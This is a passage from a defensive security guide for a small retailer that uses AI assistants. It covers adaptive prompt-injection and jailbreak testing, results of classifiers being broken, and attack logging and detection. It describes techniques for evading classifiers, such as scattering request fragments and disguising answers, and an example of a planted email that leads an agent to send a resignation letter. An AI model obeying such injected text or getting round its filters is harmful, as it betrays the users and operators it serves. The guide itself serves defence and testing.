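The redesign also takes staff time. If, to use invented figures again, 60 of 200 daily messages are labelled "other" and each takes three minutes, staff will spend three hours a day on work that the old assistant did alone. Managers will be tempted to let the drafts go out automatically, which would restore much of the old danger. A safer way to save time is to find the most common question among those 60 and add a label and a prepared reply for it.

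## Hardening the model and testing it against attackers who adapt

After the redesign, the main remaining risk with Pellwick's email assistant is that a busy employee will send a draft containing a false promise. The published jailbreak of the chat service also still works. For both problems, Pellwick would like a model that is harder to mislead or a filter that catches hostile text. Developers of these defences have often reported that almost no attacks succeeded. How reliable those results are depends mainly on whether the testers could study the defence and change their attacks in response.

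### What each measure does to a message

| Measure | What it does | Who can apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive prompt | Adds instructions or markers to the text that the model reads | The operator |
| Training on known attacks | Changes the model so that it ignores or refuses similar inputs more often | The supplier, or an operator that runs an open-weight model |
| Input classifier | Scores incoming text and blocks it before the model reads it | Either |
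| Output classifier | Scores the model's output and stops it if it looks harmful | Either |
| Hidden check | Tests whether incoming text changes what a model does | Either |
| Filter update | Teaches a classifier to block a newly seen attack | Whoever controls the classifier |

Defensive prompts are the easiest protection to add. Spotlighting puts special markers in the text and tells the model which parts to trust. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material, so the model is less likely to lose track of it. Pellwick could add either in an afternoon. But both rely on the model's learned tendency to favour some instructions over others, and prompt injection defeats that tendency.

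Training on known attacks, or adversarial training, directly targets that tendency. The supplier adds hostile inputs to the training examples, each paired with the output the model should have produced. Pellwick rents its models, so its only option is to choose a supplier that does this well.

A classifier is a second, usually smaller model that scores text, and the surrounding software blocks the text if its score passes a threshold. A lower threshold stops more attacks but also blocks more harmless messages. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's first system of this kind, which pairs an output classifier with an input classifier. The output classifier checks the answer as the model produces it and defeats many common jailbreaks, while the input classifier catches attempts to get around the output classifier.

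Some less familiar defenses use hidden checks. Data Sentinel instructs a model to repeat a secret word and ignore the incoming text. If the model fails to repeat the word, the text has probably redirected it. MELON runs an agent twice, replacing the user's request with a harmless one the second time. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the instruction for that call probably came from the data it read.

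### Twelve defences and attackers who knew them

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences, adapting their methods to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although most of the defences had originally been reported to keep attack success rates near zero. Several of the researchers work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and one of the defences they broke, Model Armor, is a Google product.

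The researchers define three levels of access. An attacker with white-box access has the whole model and can compute gradients. An attacker with black-box access and scores can only send inputs and see the probability the model assigned to each possible output. At the lowest level, the attacker sees only the finished text or decision.

They used four families of attack, which all repeat the same loop of proposing an input, scoring the result, keeping the best attempts and improving on them.

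- Gradient methods played a small part. The researchers used them against only one defence and consider them unreliable for language models.
- Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model by rewarding it for success. For each case, it had 32 sessions of five attempts.
- Search methods have a language model rewrite the most promising earlier attempts, while another model grades the results. Each search could send up to 800 queries.
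- Human testers relied on their own ingenuity. More than 500 people entered a contest with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes, and they could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it ran.

Most of the prompt injection tests used AgentDojo, the benchmark on which CaMeL lost some usefulness. The researchers selected 80 combinations of an ordinary task and an attack goal. The table below shows the share of those goals that an attack achieved and the share of all AgentDojo's ordinary tasks that the agent completed. The fixed attack is a standard template that comes with the benchmark.

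| Defence | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search attack, GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI (classifier) | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard (classifier) | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard (classifier) | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
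| Model Armor (classifier) | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON (hidden check) | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

The search attack achieved three quarters of the attacker's goals against an undefended GPT-5 Mini, while the fixed attack never succeeded, with or without a defence. A buyer who saw only the fixed attack's result would wrongly think the model needed no protection.

The best-known result concerns the two prompting defences, for which Nasr and colleagues report attack success rates as low as 1% under fixed attacks and above 95% under the search. Their full results show that the 1% comes from a single pairing, Spotlighting with MetaSecAlign, a model already trained to resist injection. Success against that pairing rose from 1% to 99%, and success against prompt sandwiching on the same model rose from 4% to 99%. The increase is real, but it would have been smaller on a different model. On Gemini,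 the fixed attack already worked more than a fifth of the time, and on GPT-5 Mini the search achieved only 47% of its goals against one defence and 69% against the other.

The defences that rely on training did no better. The reported attack success rate against MetaSecAlign was 2%, but the search succeeded 96% of the time. Attacks using reinforcement learning succeeded in every case the researchers tried against two others, StruQ and Circuit Breakers. They also beat RPO, a computer-optimised defensive prompt against jailbreaks, 98% of the time. Models protected by Data Sentinel did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy under the same kind of attack.

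People beat every challenge in the contest. On 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, the people together achieved every goal, while the search achieved 69%. The best individual who tried all of them achieved 75%, so much of the human advantage came from having many people try.

The contest also shows why anyone reporting a success rate should say what they are counting. In one challenge that used GPT-5 Mini with prompt sandwiching, only 0.2% of submissions worked, but someone still won the challenge. A seller could truthfully advertise that defence as stopping 99.8% of attempts, even though attackers achieved their goal.

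### What the twelve failures leave open

The researchers tested whether each defence could be beaten and deliberately did not study how hard it was to beat. They assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and did not report what the attacks cost in money. Their attackers also received feedback that a real one might lack. The search against the classifiers had access to each classifier's confidence score, but a fraudster who emails Pellwick sees only the reply, if there is one.

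When the search succeeded, though, it typically needed only 13 to 46 queries against Gemini, depending on the defence, and 38 to 110 against GPT-5 Mini. A fraudster could probably practise this cheaply on a rented copy of the model, although an attack that worked there might fail on Pellwick's system, which has different instructions and tools.

Spotlighting cut the attack success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47% of 80 scenarios, a bigger difference than chance would normally produce in a sample of that size. Nasr and colleagues nonetheless conclude that the prompting defences add no robustness to an undefended model, which fits the Gemini results. The evidence that Spotlighting helped GPT-5 Mini is weak, because the search made only one run at each scenario and its results varied a good deal between runs. People in the contest did not find GPT-5 Mini consistently harder to attack when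 it used Spotlighting. The researchers expect that a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini as well, but they did not test this.

The researchers left out designs that fix an agent's actions before it reads untrusted text, because attacks on most of the chosen scenarios would be certain to fail. Their result therefore doesn't count against restricting permissions. It is a strong reason to keep those restrictions even when a filter scores well on a list of old attacks. The researchers still recommend classifiers as a limited part of a defence, because they are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attackers, who will make up most of those Pellwick faces.

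### KataGo and the weakness that came back

Adversarial training has a longer record in the board game Go, where success is easier to measure because every game has a winner. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes how researchers trained a program purely to beat KataGo, a program that plays better than any human. The new program won by getting KataGo to build a ring-shaped group of stones. KataGo misjudged the danger to this group until it was too late to save it.

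From December 2022, KataGo's developer started 0.08% of the program's practice games from positions in which this trick was under way. The original attacker gradually stopped winning, but it won again after the researchers gave it some further training against the improved KataGo. It needed more computing power for each gain in its win rate than it had against the version without this training, and the researchers thought that much more training of this kind might eventually make attacks impractical.

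*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a retrained attacker won 65% of its games against KataGo's December 2023 version, a year after the special training began. In February 2024, the developer added examples of the new attacks to the practice games. Another retrained attacker then won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions before each move. The original attack had won more often than that against KataGo without the special training, so the training did narrow the weakness. But about a year and a half of work on one published flaw, in a game with fixed rules, did not remove it.

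Training a model on an attack protects the system from people who copy that attack and makes a new version somewhat harder to find. A supplier who announces that its model now resists a published jailbreak has probably achieved this much.

### Classifiers that cost attackers days

The strongest evidence that hardening is worthwhile comes from Anthropic's classifiers, which are designed to stop jailbreaks that would extract help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version of these classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. That version also made the model 23.7% more expensive to run and caused it to refuse an extra 0.38% of harmless requests.

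Before that, Anthropic had invited outsiders to break a prototype by finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. In two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, for a prize of up to $15,000, and nobody succeeded. Willison was disappointed that the challenge required a universal jailbreak, because a method that answered only some of the questions would also have exposed a worrying gap. Anthropic has since acknowledged that its bounty testing found one universal jailbreak, presumably in the public round that followed.

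*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how testers got past the first version of Anthropic's classifiers and what Anthropic changed. Some attacks scattered pieces of a request through harmless material. Others had the model disguise its answer so that it looked harmless to a classifier that had not read the question. Anthropic therefore replaced the separate classifiers with one that reads the question and answer together. Two of these disguises also reduced the model's score on a set of hard science questions from 74% to 32% and 49%, so a successful jailbreak may produce worse answers than the model normally would.

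The new classifier cost 50% more to run. To reduce the cost, Anthropic added a probe, a simple calculation on the numbers that the main model produces internally. The model produces these numbers anyway, so the probe adds almost nothing to the cost. The probe checks all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to the more expensive classifier, and the software then combines the two scores. Only a company that runs the model itself can use this kind of probe. The full system adds roughly 1% to the cost of running the model.

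Testers spent about 1,736 hours and made about 198,000 attempts to break the finished system. They found one serious weakness, after 30 hours of work, and no universal jailbreak. The rate of 0.005 serious weaknesses per thousand attempts is the lowest of the four systems the researchers compared, but one success is very little to base a rate on. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates that fit the count reasonably well, runs from about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand. That range includes the measured rates for all three earlier systems, which were between 0.009 and 0.019. The new system is much cheaper, but the counts don't establish that it is harder to break than the earlier ones.

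The drop in refusals also depends on the baseline. Anthropic advertises an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05% of requests. But when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design with newer components, it refused 0.073% of requests, and their intermediate system refused 0.036%. Most of the improvement therefore came before the final design.

That intermediate system also went through its official test without anyone finding a universal jailbreak. According to a footnote, expert testers outside the bounty programme did find some, using automated tools and a lot of effort. An unclaimed bounty is therefore good evidence that the entrants couldn't break the system, but the next attacker may be better equipped.

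A classifier can also miss attacks because it isn't running on some of the traffic. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers did not cover contractor traffic for 11 months. An operator can make the same mistake by adding a second route to the model, such as an internal tool, that skips its own filter.

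### Updating a filter after a new attack

Suppliers can retrain a classifier much faster than they can retrain a large model. After Amazon reported a way around Claude Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic released a new version with an improved classifier aimed at the technique, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. An operator with its own filter can add a rule for an exact phrase in minutes. That rule stops attacks that reuse the phrase unchanged, and a classifier retrained on many variations of the attack should stop some of the others.

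Blocking jailbreaks quickly can make them unprofitable to find, even though new ones keep appearing. Suppose a new jailbreak costs C to find, works for T days and is worth g a day to the attacker. Finding it pays only if g × T > C. Hardening raises C, and quick filter updates shorten T. To take invented figures, if the search costs £300 of someone's time and the result is worth £20 a day, the jailbreak has to last more than 15 days to be profitable. A supplier that blocks it in three days makes the search unprofitable. This reasoning does not apply to an attacker who needs only one answer, and the supplier has to learn of the attack before it can block it.

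Quick updates can also block too much. Fable 5 launched with a classifier that sent almost all biology questions to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that this let the company release the model without waiting for a more precise classifier. Anthropic then spent several weeks rewriting the rules, consulting experts and retraining the classifier. In Anthropic's own tests, the new version sent about 85% fewer requests to the weaker model. The company checked that the classifier still generally caught harmful requests, but gives no figure for how many it now misses.

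Such a change can affect a shop. If Pellwick's chat service used a model with a broad biology filter, a question about tick bites might go to the weaker model, and customers would get worse answers even though nobody at Pellwick had changed anything. After any announced filter update, someone should rerun a set of ordinary questions as well as the known attacks.

OpenAI tries to find new attacks before outsiders do. Its *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a language model trained by reinforcement learning to attack the company's browser agent. The attacking model proposes a hostile page or email, a simulator runs the agent on it, and the attacking model receives a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. It can revise the attack several times before submitting a final version. OpenAI's attacker has an advantage over outsiders because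 they don't see the agent's reasoning.

In one attack it found, a planted email made the agent send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive instead of the out-of-office reply the user had asked for. OpenAI trains new versions of the agent against the attacks that currently work and uses those attacks to improve monitoring and other safeguards. One such version had reached all Atlas users by December 2025.

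This is closer to what Nasr and colleagues recommend than training on a fixed list is. They point out that in earlier research on image classifiers, training gave meaningful protection only when new attacks were part of the training loop, and then only against the kinds of attack in that loop. But OpenAI gives no success rates from before and after its update, so an operator cannot tell how much safer the agent became. Its advice to users is more immediately useful. It suggests keeping the agent logged out of accounts that a task doesn't need and giving it narrow instructions.

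### How long experts need

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures a model's hardening by how long its experts take to jailbreak the model. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a fortyfold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, for certain kinds of malicious request. Computer Weekly reports that the time to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models. The institute has still found weaknesses in every system it has tested. In May 2026, The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that the institute's team had needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT.

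The six hours an expert needed to find a jailbreak would deter the curious visitor in Pellwick's threat model, who has one free evening, but not a criminal group that expects to use the method for months. That protection ends once someone publishes the jailbreak, because later users don't have to find it themselves. Automation may also shorten the search. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute introduced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

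These times also vary with the supplier and the request. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, said that some suppliers' latest models took his team about 30 minutes and others about five hours. Suppliers have concentrated on a few kinds of dangerous request, and other requests to a well-defended model took about ten minutes. An email that gets a false refund promise into a draft is probably not among the misuses suppliers have worked hardest to stop. So Pellwick can't assume that a model that resists questions about weapons for hours will do as well with its customers' mail, and has to test that itself.

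### A test that an operator can run

Pellwick can test with two people in two or three days, using an isolated copy of the system with invented customers. It should first check that its supplier contracts allow such testing.

1. Write the goals. Take them from the threat models, and give each a clear way to tell whether it happened. One goal might be a draft that promises a refund missing from the order system. Another might be a message that contains part of a different customer's address. The testers can give the invented customers unique addresses and have ordinary code search all output for them. Nasr and colleagues warn that models used as judges make mistakes and that attackers can fool them, so a person should check every reported success.
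2. Fix the budget in advance. Set the number of attempts per goal and the number of hours, or managers may end the test when the result looks good. In the AgentDojo tests, the search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, so 200 attempts per goal is a reasonable start.
3. Let the testers see the defence. Give them the system prompt, the filter and, if possible, its scores. MELON shows how much this can matter, since the search achieved 76% of its goals against one model without knowledge of the defence and 95% with it. If only outsiders' knowledge is realistic for some goal, test that separately and label the result.
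4. Hold out some attacks. Before anyone adjusts the defence, set aside a group of known attacks that the people making adjustments will not see. Divide them by method, because rewordings of one trick in both groups would make the defence look better than it is. Once someone has used a held-out attack to improve the defence, it belongs with the known ones.
5. Measure the useful work lost. Run a few hundred ordinary messages with and without the defence, and count wrong answers and wrongful blocks. On Gemini, the Protect AI classifier cut completed tasks from 74% to 39%, which most businesses would notice within a day.
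6. Report intervals and units. State whether the rate refers to attempts or goals, how many there were, and what range of true rates would fit the result.
7. Repeat after every change to the model, system prompt, tools or filter. A script can rerun the saved attacks each week, which also helps catch changes that the supplier didn't announce. When the model changes, people should attack it afresh. Spotlighting let through 99% of the search's goals on one model and 47% on another, so an old result says little about a new model.

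Even careful researchers can get the fourth step wrong. Cunningham and colleagues followed good practice by comparing classifiers on attacks from testers whose work had never entered the training data. But they then gave each pair of classifiers whichever weights did best on those same attacks. This probably inflated the combined scores a little. Equal weights did almost as well for the best pair, so the effect there was likely small.

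The harm done by wrongly blocking a message depends on what happens to it. Suppose, using invented figures, that one email in 10,000 is an attack, and that a filter catches 90% of attacks but wrongly flags 1% of innocent messages. Of 10,000 emails, it will flag about 100 innocent ones and probably the attack, so only about one flagged message in 110 will be an attack. At 200 emails a day, Pellwick would get about two false alarms daily. That is fine if flagged messages go to staff, but if the filter deletes them, customers will wait for replies that never come.

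Not every finding needs a repair. For jailbreaks that help with hacking, Anthropic has drafted a severity scale from 0 to 4. The score depends on how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use and how easily an attacker could find it. A jailbreak that gives the attacker nothing new scores 0 regardless of the other factors. The published jailbreak of Pellwick's chat service would get the highest rating for being easy to find, but if it produces only what a search engine would, it still scores 0 overall, and Pellwick can spend its time on the drafts instead.

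### What no successes in a hundred attempts means

Suppose that Pellwick's testers make 100 independent attempts and none succeeds. The true success rate p may still be above zero. To find the largest rate that fits the result at 95% confidence, take the formula for repeated attempts, set the chance that all 100 fail to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.0295

So a perfect score is compatible with a true attack success rate of about 3%. At that rate, an attacker making another 100 attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success. Some statistics programs give 3.6% for the same test because they split the 5% between the two ends of a range.

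For larger tests, 3 divided by the number of attempts is a good approximation.

| Successes | Independent attempts | Highest true rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 26% |
| 0 | 20 | 14% |
| 0 | 100 | 3% |
| 0 | 300 | 1% |
| 0 | 3,000 | 0.1% |

The attempts are often less independent than they look. If the testers write ten attacks and run each ten times, they have 100 attempts but only ten ideas. The repeats measure how much the model's random choice of words matters. If no idea works, the result is still compatible with up to 26% of similar ideas working, as in the first row. Attempts are also not independent when a tester learns from each failure, as a good tester does. Pellwick should then count goals instead of attempts. If a tester with 200 attempts per goal fails at all 20 goals, the result is compatible with success at up to 14% of similar goals for a tester with the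 same skill and budget.

When some attacks succeed, the test gives both a lower and an upper bound on the true success rate. Two successes in 100 independent attempts are consistent with a true rate of about 0.2% to 7%, and five with about 1.6% to 11%. If the old filter let through five attacks and its replacement let through two, Pellwick can't yet tell whether the new one is better. It could run several hundred more attempts, or choose the filter that blocks fewer customers.

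The interval accounts for sampling error but not for attack methods that none of the testers thought of. Most of the 12 defences failed to such methods after their makers had measured attack success rates near zero. Pellwick should record the interval in the register with the model version, the budget and the testers' level of access. If the testers get a false promise into 3 of 20 drafts, the interval is about 3% to 38%. Even 3% is too high for drafts to go out without a person checking them.

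## Monitoring for attacks and responding to them

Even after the redesign and the tests, some hostile emails will get past Pellwick's models, and somebody may have been inside its Langflow server for months without anyone noticing. To find out, the company needs records that it started keeping before the attack, because it can't go back and log connections the server has already made.

### What to record, and for how long

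The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six security agencies from five countries, advises operators to monitor an agent's internal steps as well as its inputs and outputs. According to TechInformed, the agencies want operators to monitor memory and reasoning, among other things. But the agencies concede that long chains of reasoning produce large, repetitive logs in which useful signs are hard to find. A small operator can start with records that would answer a specific question after an attack.

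| Layer | What to record | Question it answers | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | Sender, text, model version | Who sent the hostile text? | High, since these are customers' own words |
| Retrieved documents | Name, version and hash of each document | Where did an injected instruction come from? | Low, if the log holds no copy |
| Tool calls | Tool, arguments, result, and the customer it acted for | What did the attacker reach? | Medium, since arguments include order numbers and addresses |
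| Outbound connections | Program, destination, amount of data | Did anything leave? | Low |
| Key use | Which key, from which internet address | Is somebody else using it? | Low |
| Configuration changes | Who changed a prompt, tool, workflow or permission, with the old and new versions | Did the attacker leave something behind? | Low |

Each entry needs an accurate time and a number linking it to the request that caused it, so that someone can follow one email from the mailbox to the order database and out again. Entries also need the customer's identity. When an attacker misuses an agent's permissions, a trusted account carries out every action, so the audit log looks legitimate, as the agencies warn. An entry such as "The assistant opened order 4417" looks normal unless the log also shows that the email came from a different customer.

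The logs should be on another machine, where neither the agent nor an intruder on its server can change them. The agencies describe an agent with broad permissions that installs security updates. When someone asks it to install a patch and also clean up the firewall logs, it does both. Intruders delete records deliberately. *Same Target, Different Playbooks*, by Reiter, Menjivar and Garrity of VulnCheck, describes an intruder who turned off audit logging on a Langflow server that the firm had set up as a decoy. Pellwick should therefore have an alert for any server that stops sending logs.

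The same intruder first got in on 22 April 2026 and started mining cryptocurrency 37 days later, on 29 May. An operator that kept logs for 30 days would have lost the record of the break-in even if it noticed the mining immediately. The memo *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (Vought, 2026) requires US federal agencies to keep logs immediately searchable for six months and retrievable for a year. However, the level that agencies must reach on the memo's own maturity scale requires only three months of searchable logs. The memo replaces one from 2021 that made agencies keep vast quantities of data without a clear use, which most agencies found neither feasible nor affordable.

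Keeping everything also puts customers' privacy at risk. Customers write about illnesses and family quarrels when they explain why a tent must arrive by Friday, and every extra copy of a message increases the risk that someone steals it. Pellwick already has the messages in its mailbox, so the log can hold a reference to each one instead of its text. Pellwick could keep the models' drafts for 90 days and the other records for a year, and remove passwords and keys before anything reaches the log. After 90 days, it could no longer see what a rejected draft contained, which seems acceptable. The choice is harder for agents that work for hours across many accounts. The Frontier Model Forum lists monitoring them without compromising users' privacy as an open research question.

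### A sign for each weakness

Every entry in Pellwick's patch list and register should name a sign that an attacker is using the weakness. If nobody can think of one, the operator has to rely entirely on permissions.

| Weakness | Sign that someone is using it | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Langflow flaws that run code | Langflow opens a command shell or reads a password file, then contacts an unfamiliar address | An engineer doing maintenance |
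| Injection into the labelling model | Answers outside the four labels, or one sender trying many variations of a message | A confused customer |
| Injection into the drafting model | A draft with a refund, link or address that is not in the order system | A model error |
| Jailbreak of the chat service | Several refusals, then a long answer about something other than camping | A customer rewording a real question |
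| Theft of the model supplier's key | Use from an address outside Pellwick, or a jump in spending | A new server |

The Langflow row is based on attacks on Sysdig's decoys in March. Sysdig matches each stage of those attacks to a detection rule, such as one that reacts when a program downloads a script and immediately runs it. Because the rules describe behaviour after the break-in, they work whichever flaw the attacker used, even an unpublished one, as does any other tool that watches what programs do.

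Attackers can avoid leaving recognizable text much more easily than they can use a stolen key without connecting from a network address. Help Net Security reports that the operator who tried two Langflow flaws on one server also inserted a prompt into hijacked workflows asking them to leak API keys. A filter could look for that prompt's wording, but the next attacker could word it differently.

### Why most alerts are false

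Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests a day, of which 10 are attacks. Its detector catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless requests. It will catch about 10 attacks and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so only about 1% of its alerts will be for actual attacks. If each alert takes five minutes to check, a day's alerts will take about 84 hours.

With π for the share of requests that are attacks, d for the detection rate and f for the false alarm rate, the share of alerts that are real is

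π × d / (π × d + (1 − π) × f)

Raising the detection rate d from 99% to 100% would barely change the share of alerts that are real. For half the alerts to be real, the false-positive rate f would have to fall to about 1 in 100,000, a hundredth of its current value. A seller who advertises only the detection rate therefore leaves out the false-positive rate, which determines whether the product is usable.

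Combining two signals can reduce the false alarms. Suppose a second detector checks for connections to unfamiliar addresses, and flags 90% of attacks and 0.1% of harmless requests. If the two detectors make mistakes independently, alerting only when both flag a request leaves about nine real alerts a day and one false one. But mistakes often have a common cause, such as a customer pasting in a web page, which may trigger both detectors. If 10% of the harmless requests that the text detector flags also trigger the other one, there will be about 100 false alarms a day, and only 8% of alerts will be real.

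Watching actions instead of text helps by changing π. Suppose that only 1,000 of the million requests lead to a sensitive action, such as sending data to a new recipient, and that 8 of the 10 attacks are among them. A check on those actions with the same 99% and 0.1% rates would produce about eight real alerts and one false one. It misses the two attacks that never reach a sensitive action, but those also do less damage. (All of these figures are invented.)

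Some events are so rare in normal use that a single one deserves attention. In Help Net Security's *Credential harvesting goes from fringe activity to major exploitation trend* (2026), Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck gives the example of web requests that try to reach private files outside a public folder. Pellwick can also set up such an event by adding an invented customer's order to its database. No employee or program has any reason to open that order, so any access to it warrants an immediate phone call.

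### What decoy servers have recorded

A decoy server largely avoids the base-rate problem because it has no customers, so nearly everything it records comes from people looking for systems to attack or study.

GreyNoise's *Threat Actors Actively Targeting LLMs* reports 91,403 sessions on its Ollama decoys between October 2025 and January 2026. Two internet addresses produced 88% of them over eleven days, trying more than 70 models in turn, probably to find misconfigured gateways that would give free use of commercial models. Their most common messages were "hi" and a question about the number of US states. A filter for hostile text would not have flagged either message, so GreyNoise advises operators to set an alert for rapid requests to many different models.

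Zenity Labs' *Scanning for AI* recorded similar probing from February to June 2026. Two sources sent about 44,000 greetings, which shows why the number of "attacks" is a poor guide to the number of attackers. One of the two also tried 40 different access keys, including well-known defaults. A single address that tries several keys is a useful warning sign, since a legitimate program has only one key.

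Defenders often can't tell who is behind the traffic. GreyNoise thinks another campaign on its decoys probably came from security researchers or bug bounty hunters. Zenity judges the activity it saw to be malicious, partly because other services had already flagged nine of the ten busiest addresses, but it acknowledges that researchers use the same techniques.

Decoys that let attackers in reveal more about what attackers do next. Reiter and colleagues counted more than 15,000 successful attempts to exploit three flaws on VulnCheck's Langflow decoys. This count doesn't show how often such attacks succeed on real servers, because the decoys were vulnerable on purpose. VulnCheck put one decoy online on 12 May, and an intruder was using it by 20 May. He ran his password stealer ten days later, and it finished in about 20 seconds. An operator watching for new programs and strange connections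 would have had ten days to catch him, rather than the 20 or so seconds available to one watching only for the theft.

Attempts to steal passwords and keys rose from about 1% of the exploitation that VulnCheck's decoys recorded in January 2026 to between 25% and 35% in September and October, according to Help Net Security. Part of the growth comes from a few popular flaws, one of which produced 68,000 of October's 99,000 records. From May, the decoys recorded 1,756 attempts from 406 addresses to steal keys for AI services, mostly OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Pellwick's Langflow server holds a key of this kind.

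### Catching an attacker who keeps trying

The earlier formula for repeated attempts assumed that nobody stopped the attacker. Suppose instead that each attempt succeeds with chance p, and that the operator catches each failure with chance d and then closes the attacker's account. An attempt that fails unnoticed, with chance (1 − p)(1 − d), puts him back where he started. His chance S of succeeding before the operator catches him is therefore

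S = p + (1 − p)(1 − d) × S

which gives

S = p / (p + (1 − p) × d)

Suppose an attacker keeps trying until an attempt succeeds or a monitor catches a failed one and the attacker is blocked. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the monitor catches 5% of failures, the attacker's overall chance of success is about 17%. Without the monitor, success would be nearly certain, so even a weak detector can help considerably.

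This result assumes the attacker has only one account. With ten fresh accounts, his chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − (1 − 0.168)¹⁰, or about 84%. He needs about six accounts on average for each success. If a success is worth £500 to him, as in the invented email assistant example earlier, he can pay up to £84 per account without losing money. If the operator caught half of all failures instead of 5%, each account would give him only a 2% chance, and a price of £10 per account would make the attack unprofitable.

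Account controls work best when new accounts cost something and detection is reasonably good. Email addresses are free, so blocking a hostile sender achieves little by itself. Pellwick could limit automatic replies to addresses with at least one paid order and send everyone else's mail to staff. It could also link accounts that share a payment card or delivery address, and limit how many messages a new customer can send in a day. Most importantly, when Pellwick catches an attack, it should block the method for every account, because an attacker with a hundred more accounts could otherwise use it again.

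The formula also assumes that catching a failure prevents the next attempt. In an intrusion Microsoft disclosed in November 2026, an AI agent found a leaked credential on GitHub and was copying data from a company's key store five minutes after it began searching. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* (2026) reports that when a batch of requests failed, the agent corrected the mistake and succeeded about 28 seconds later. The failed requests were a clear warning, but no employee could have responded in time.

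Suppose an attacker tries every 30 seconds, and someone needs an hour to close the account after an alert. The attacker can make 120 more attempts in that hour, which raises the chance of success from 17% to about 75%. Software therefore has to respond first. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. Since some alarms will be false, the automatic response should be easy to undo. Pellwick's system could hold all of a sender's messages for staff, which would delay an innocent customer by a few hours.

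### What suppliers can see and close

Model suppliers are better placed than Pellwick to notice a fraudster who sends one message to each of 3,000 shops, because many of those shops may use the same model. They can also close the accounts that attackers use to plan their work, but there is little evidence that this stops determined attackers. OpenAI could close an account linked to the attacker Unit 42 studied, but it could not cut off his access to DeepSeek's model, and the Ray attackers soon replaced the GitLab account they lost. Counts of closed accounts include only the abuse a supplier noticed and leave out attackers who came back under another name.

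Stolen keys make enforcement harder, because the thief works through somebody else's account. If a thief used Pellwick's key for something forbidden, the supplier might close Pellwick's account, and the email assistant would stop working. A low spending limit on the key reduces what a thief can do. Pellwick should also give the supplier a contact address that somebody checks even at weekends.

Published figures on how well monitoring catches prompt injection in live use are hard to find, partly because operators cannot count the attacks they miss. Most results for injection classifiers come from benchmarks. The Frontier Model Forum advises against relying on detection alone while research on prompt injection is still maturing.

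An operator can estimate its detection rate by sending itself attacks. Each month, someone at Pellwick could email the live assistant a few hostile messages about an invented customer, without warning the staff who review alerts. If the staff catch 45 of 50 such messages, the 95% interval for the detection rate is about 78% to 97%. This estimate covers only the kinds of attack the tester thought of, but unlike a benchmark, it reflects the effects of tired reviewers and ignored alerts.

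### A patched server with an intruder on it

Suppose an intruder got into Pellwick's Langflow server on 2 May, copied its two keys and added a workflow containing his own code. On 29 October, Pellwick installs version 1.13.0 without replacing the keys or checking for earlier break-ins. The version scan finds no known flaw, and somebody marks the entry as fixed.

The upgrade replaced Langflow's program files but did not change its database, so the intruder's workflow is still there and both keys still work. Files can also survive an upgrade. On VulnCheck's decoy, the intruder put a copy of his program in a storage volume, a part of the disk that people normally keep when they replace a Docker container.

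A log search might also miss the intruder. If Pellwick had kept only 90 days of logs, they would begin on 31 July, and a search for use of the flaw would find only other people's failed attempts. A year of connection records would still include the transfer on 2 May. The search should therefore cover both the break-in and what an intruder leaves behind, such as new workflows, scheduled tasks and use of the keys from unfamiliar addresses.

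*CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* notes that CISA's guidance does not address flaws that have no patch, or flaws that attackers use before CISA adds them to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog. This gap is large for Langflow, because only six of the twelve Langflow flaws that Reiter and colleagues list as having reported attacks were in the catalog. An operator that looks for intruders only when CISA's rules for ranking weaknesses would require it would skip the other six.

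### What to do after signs of a break-in

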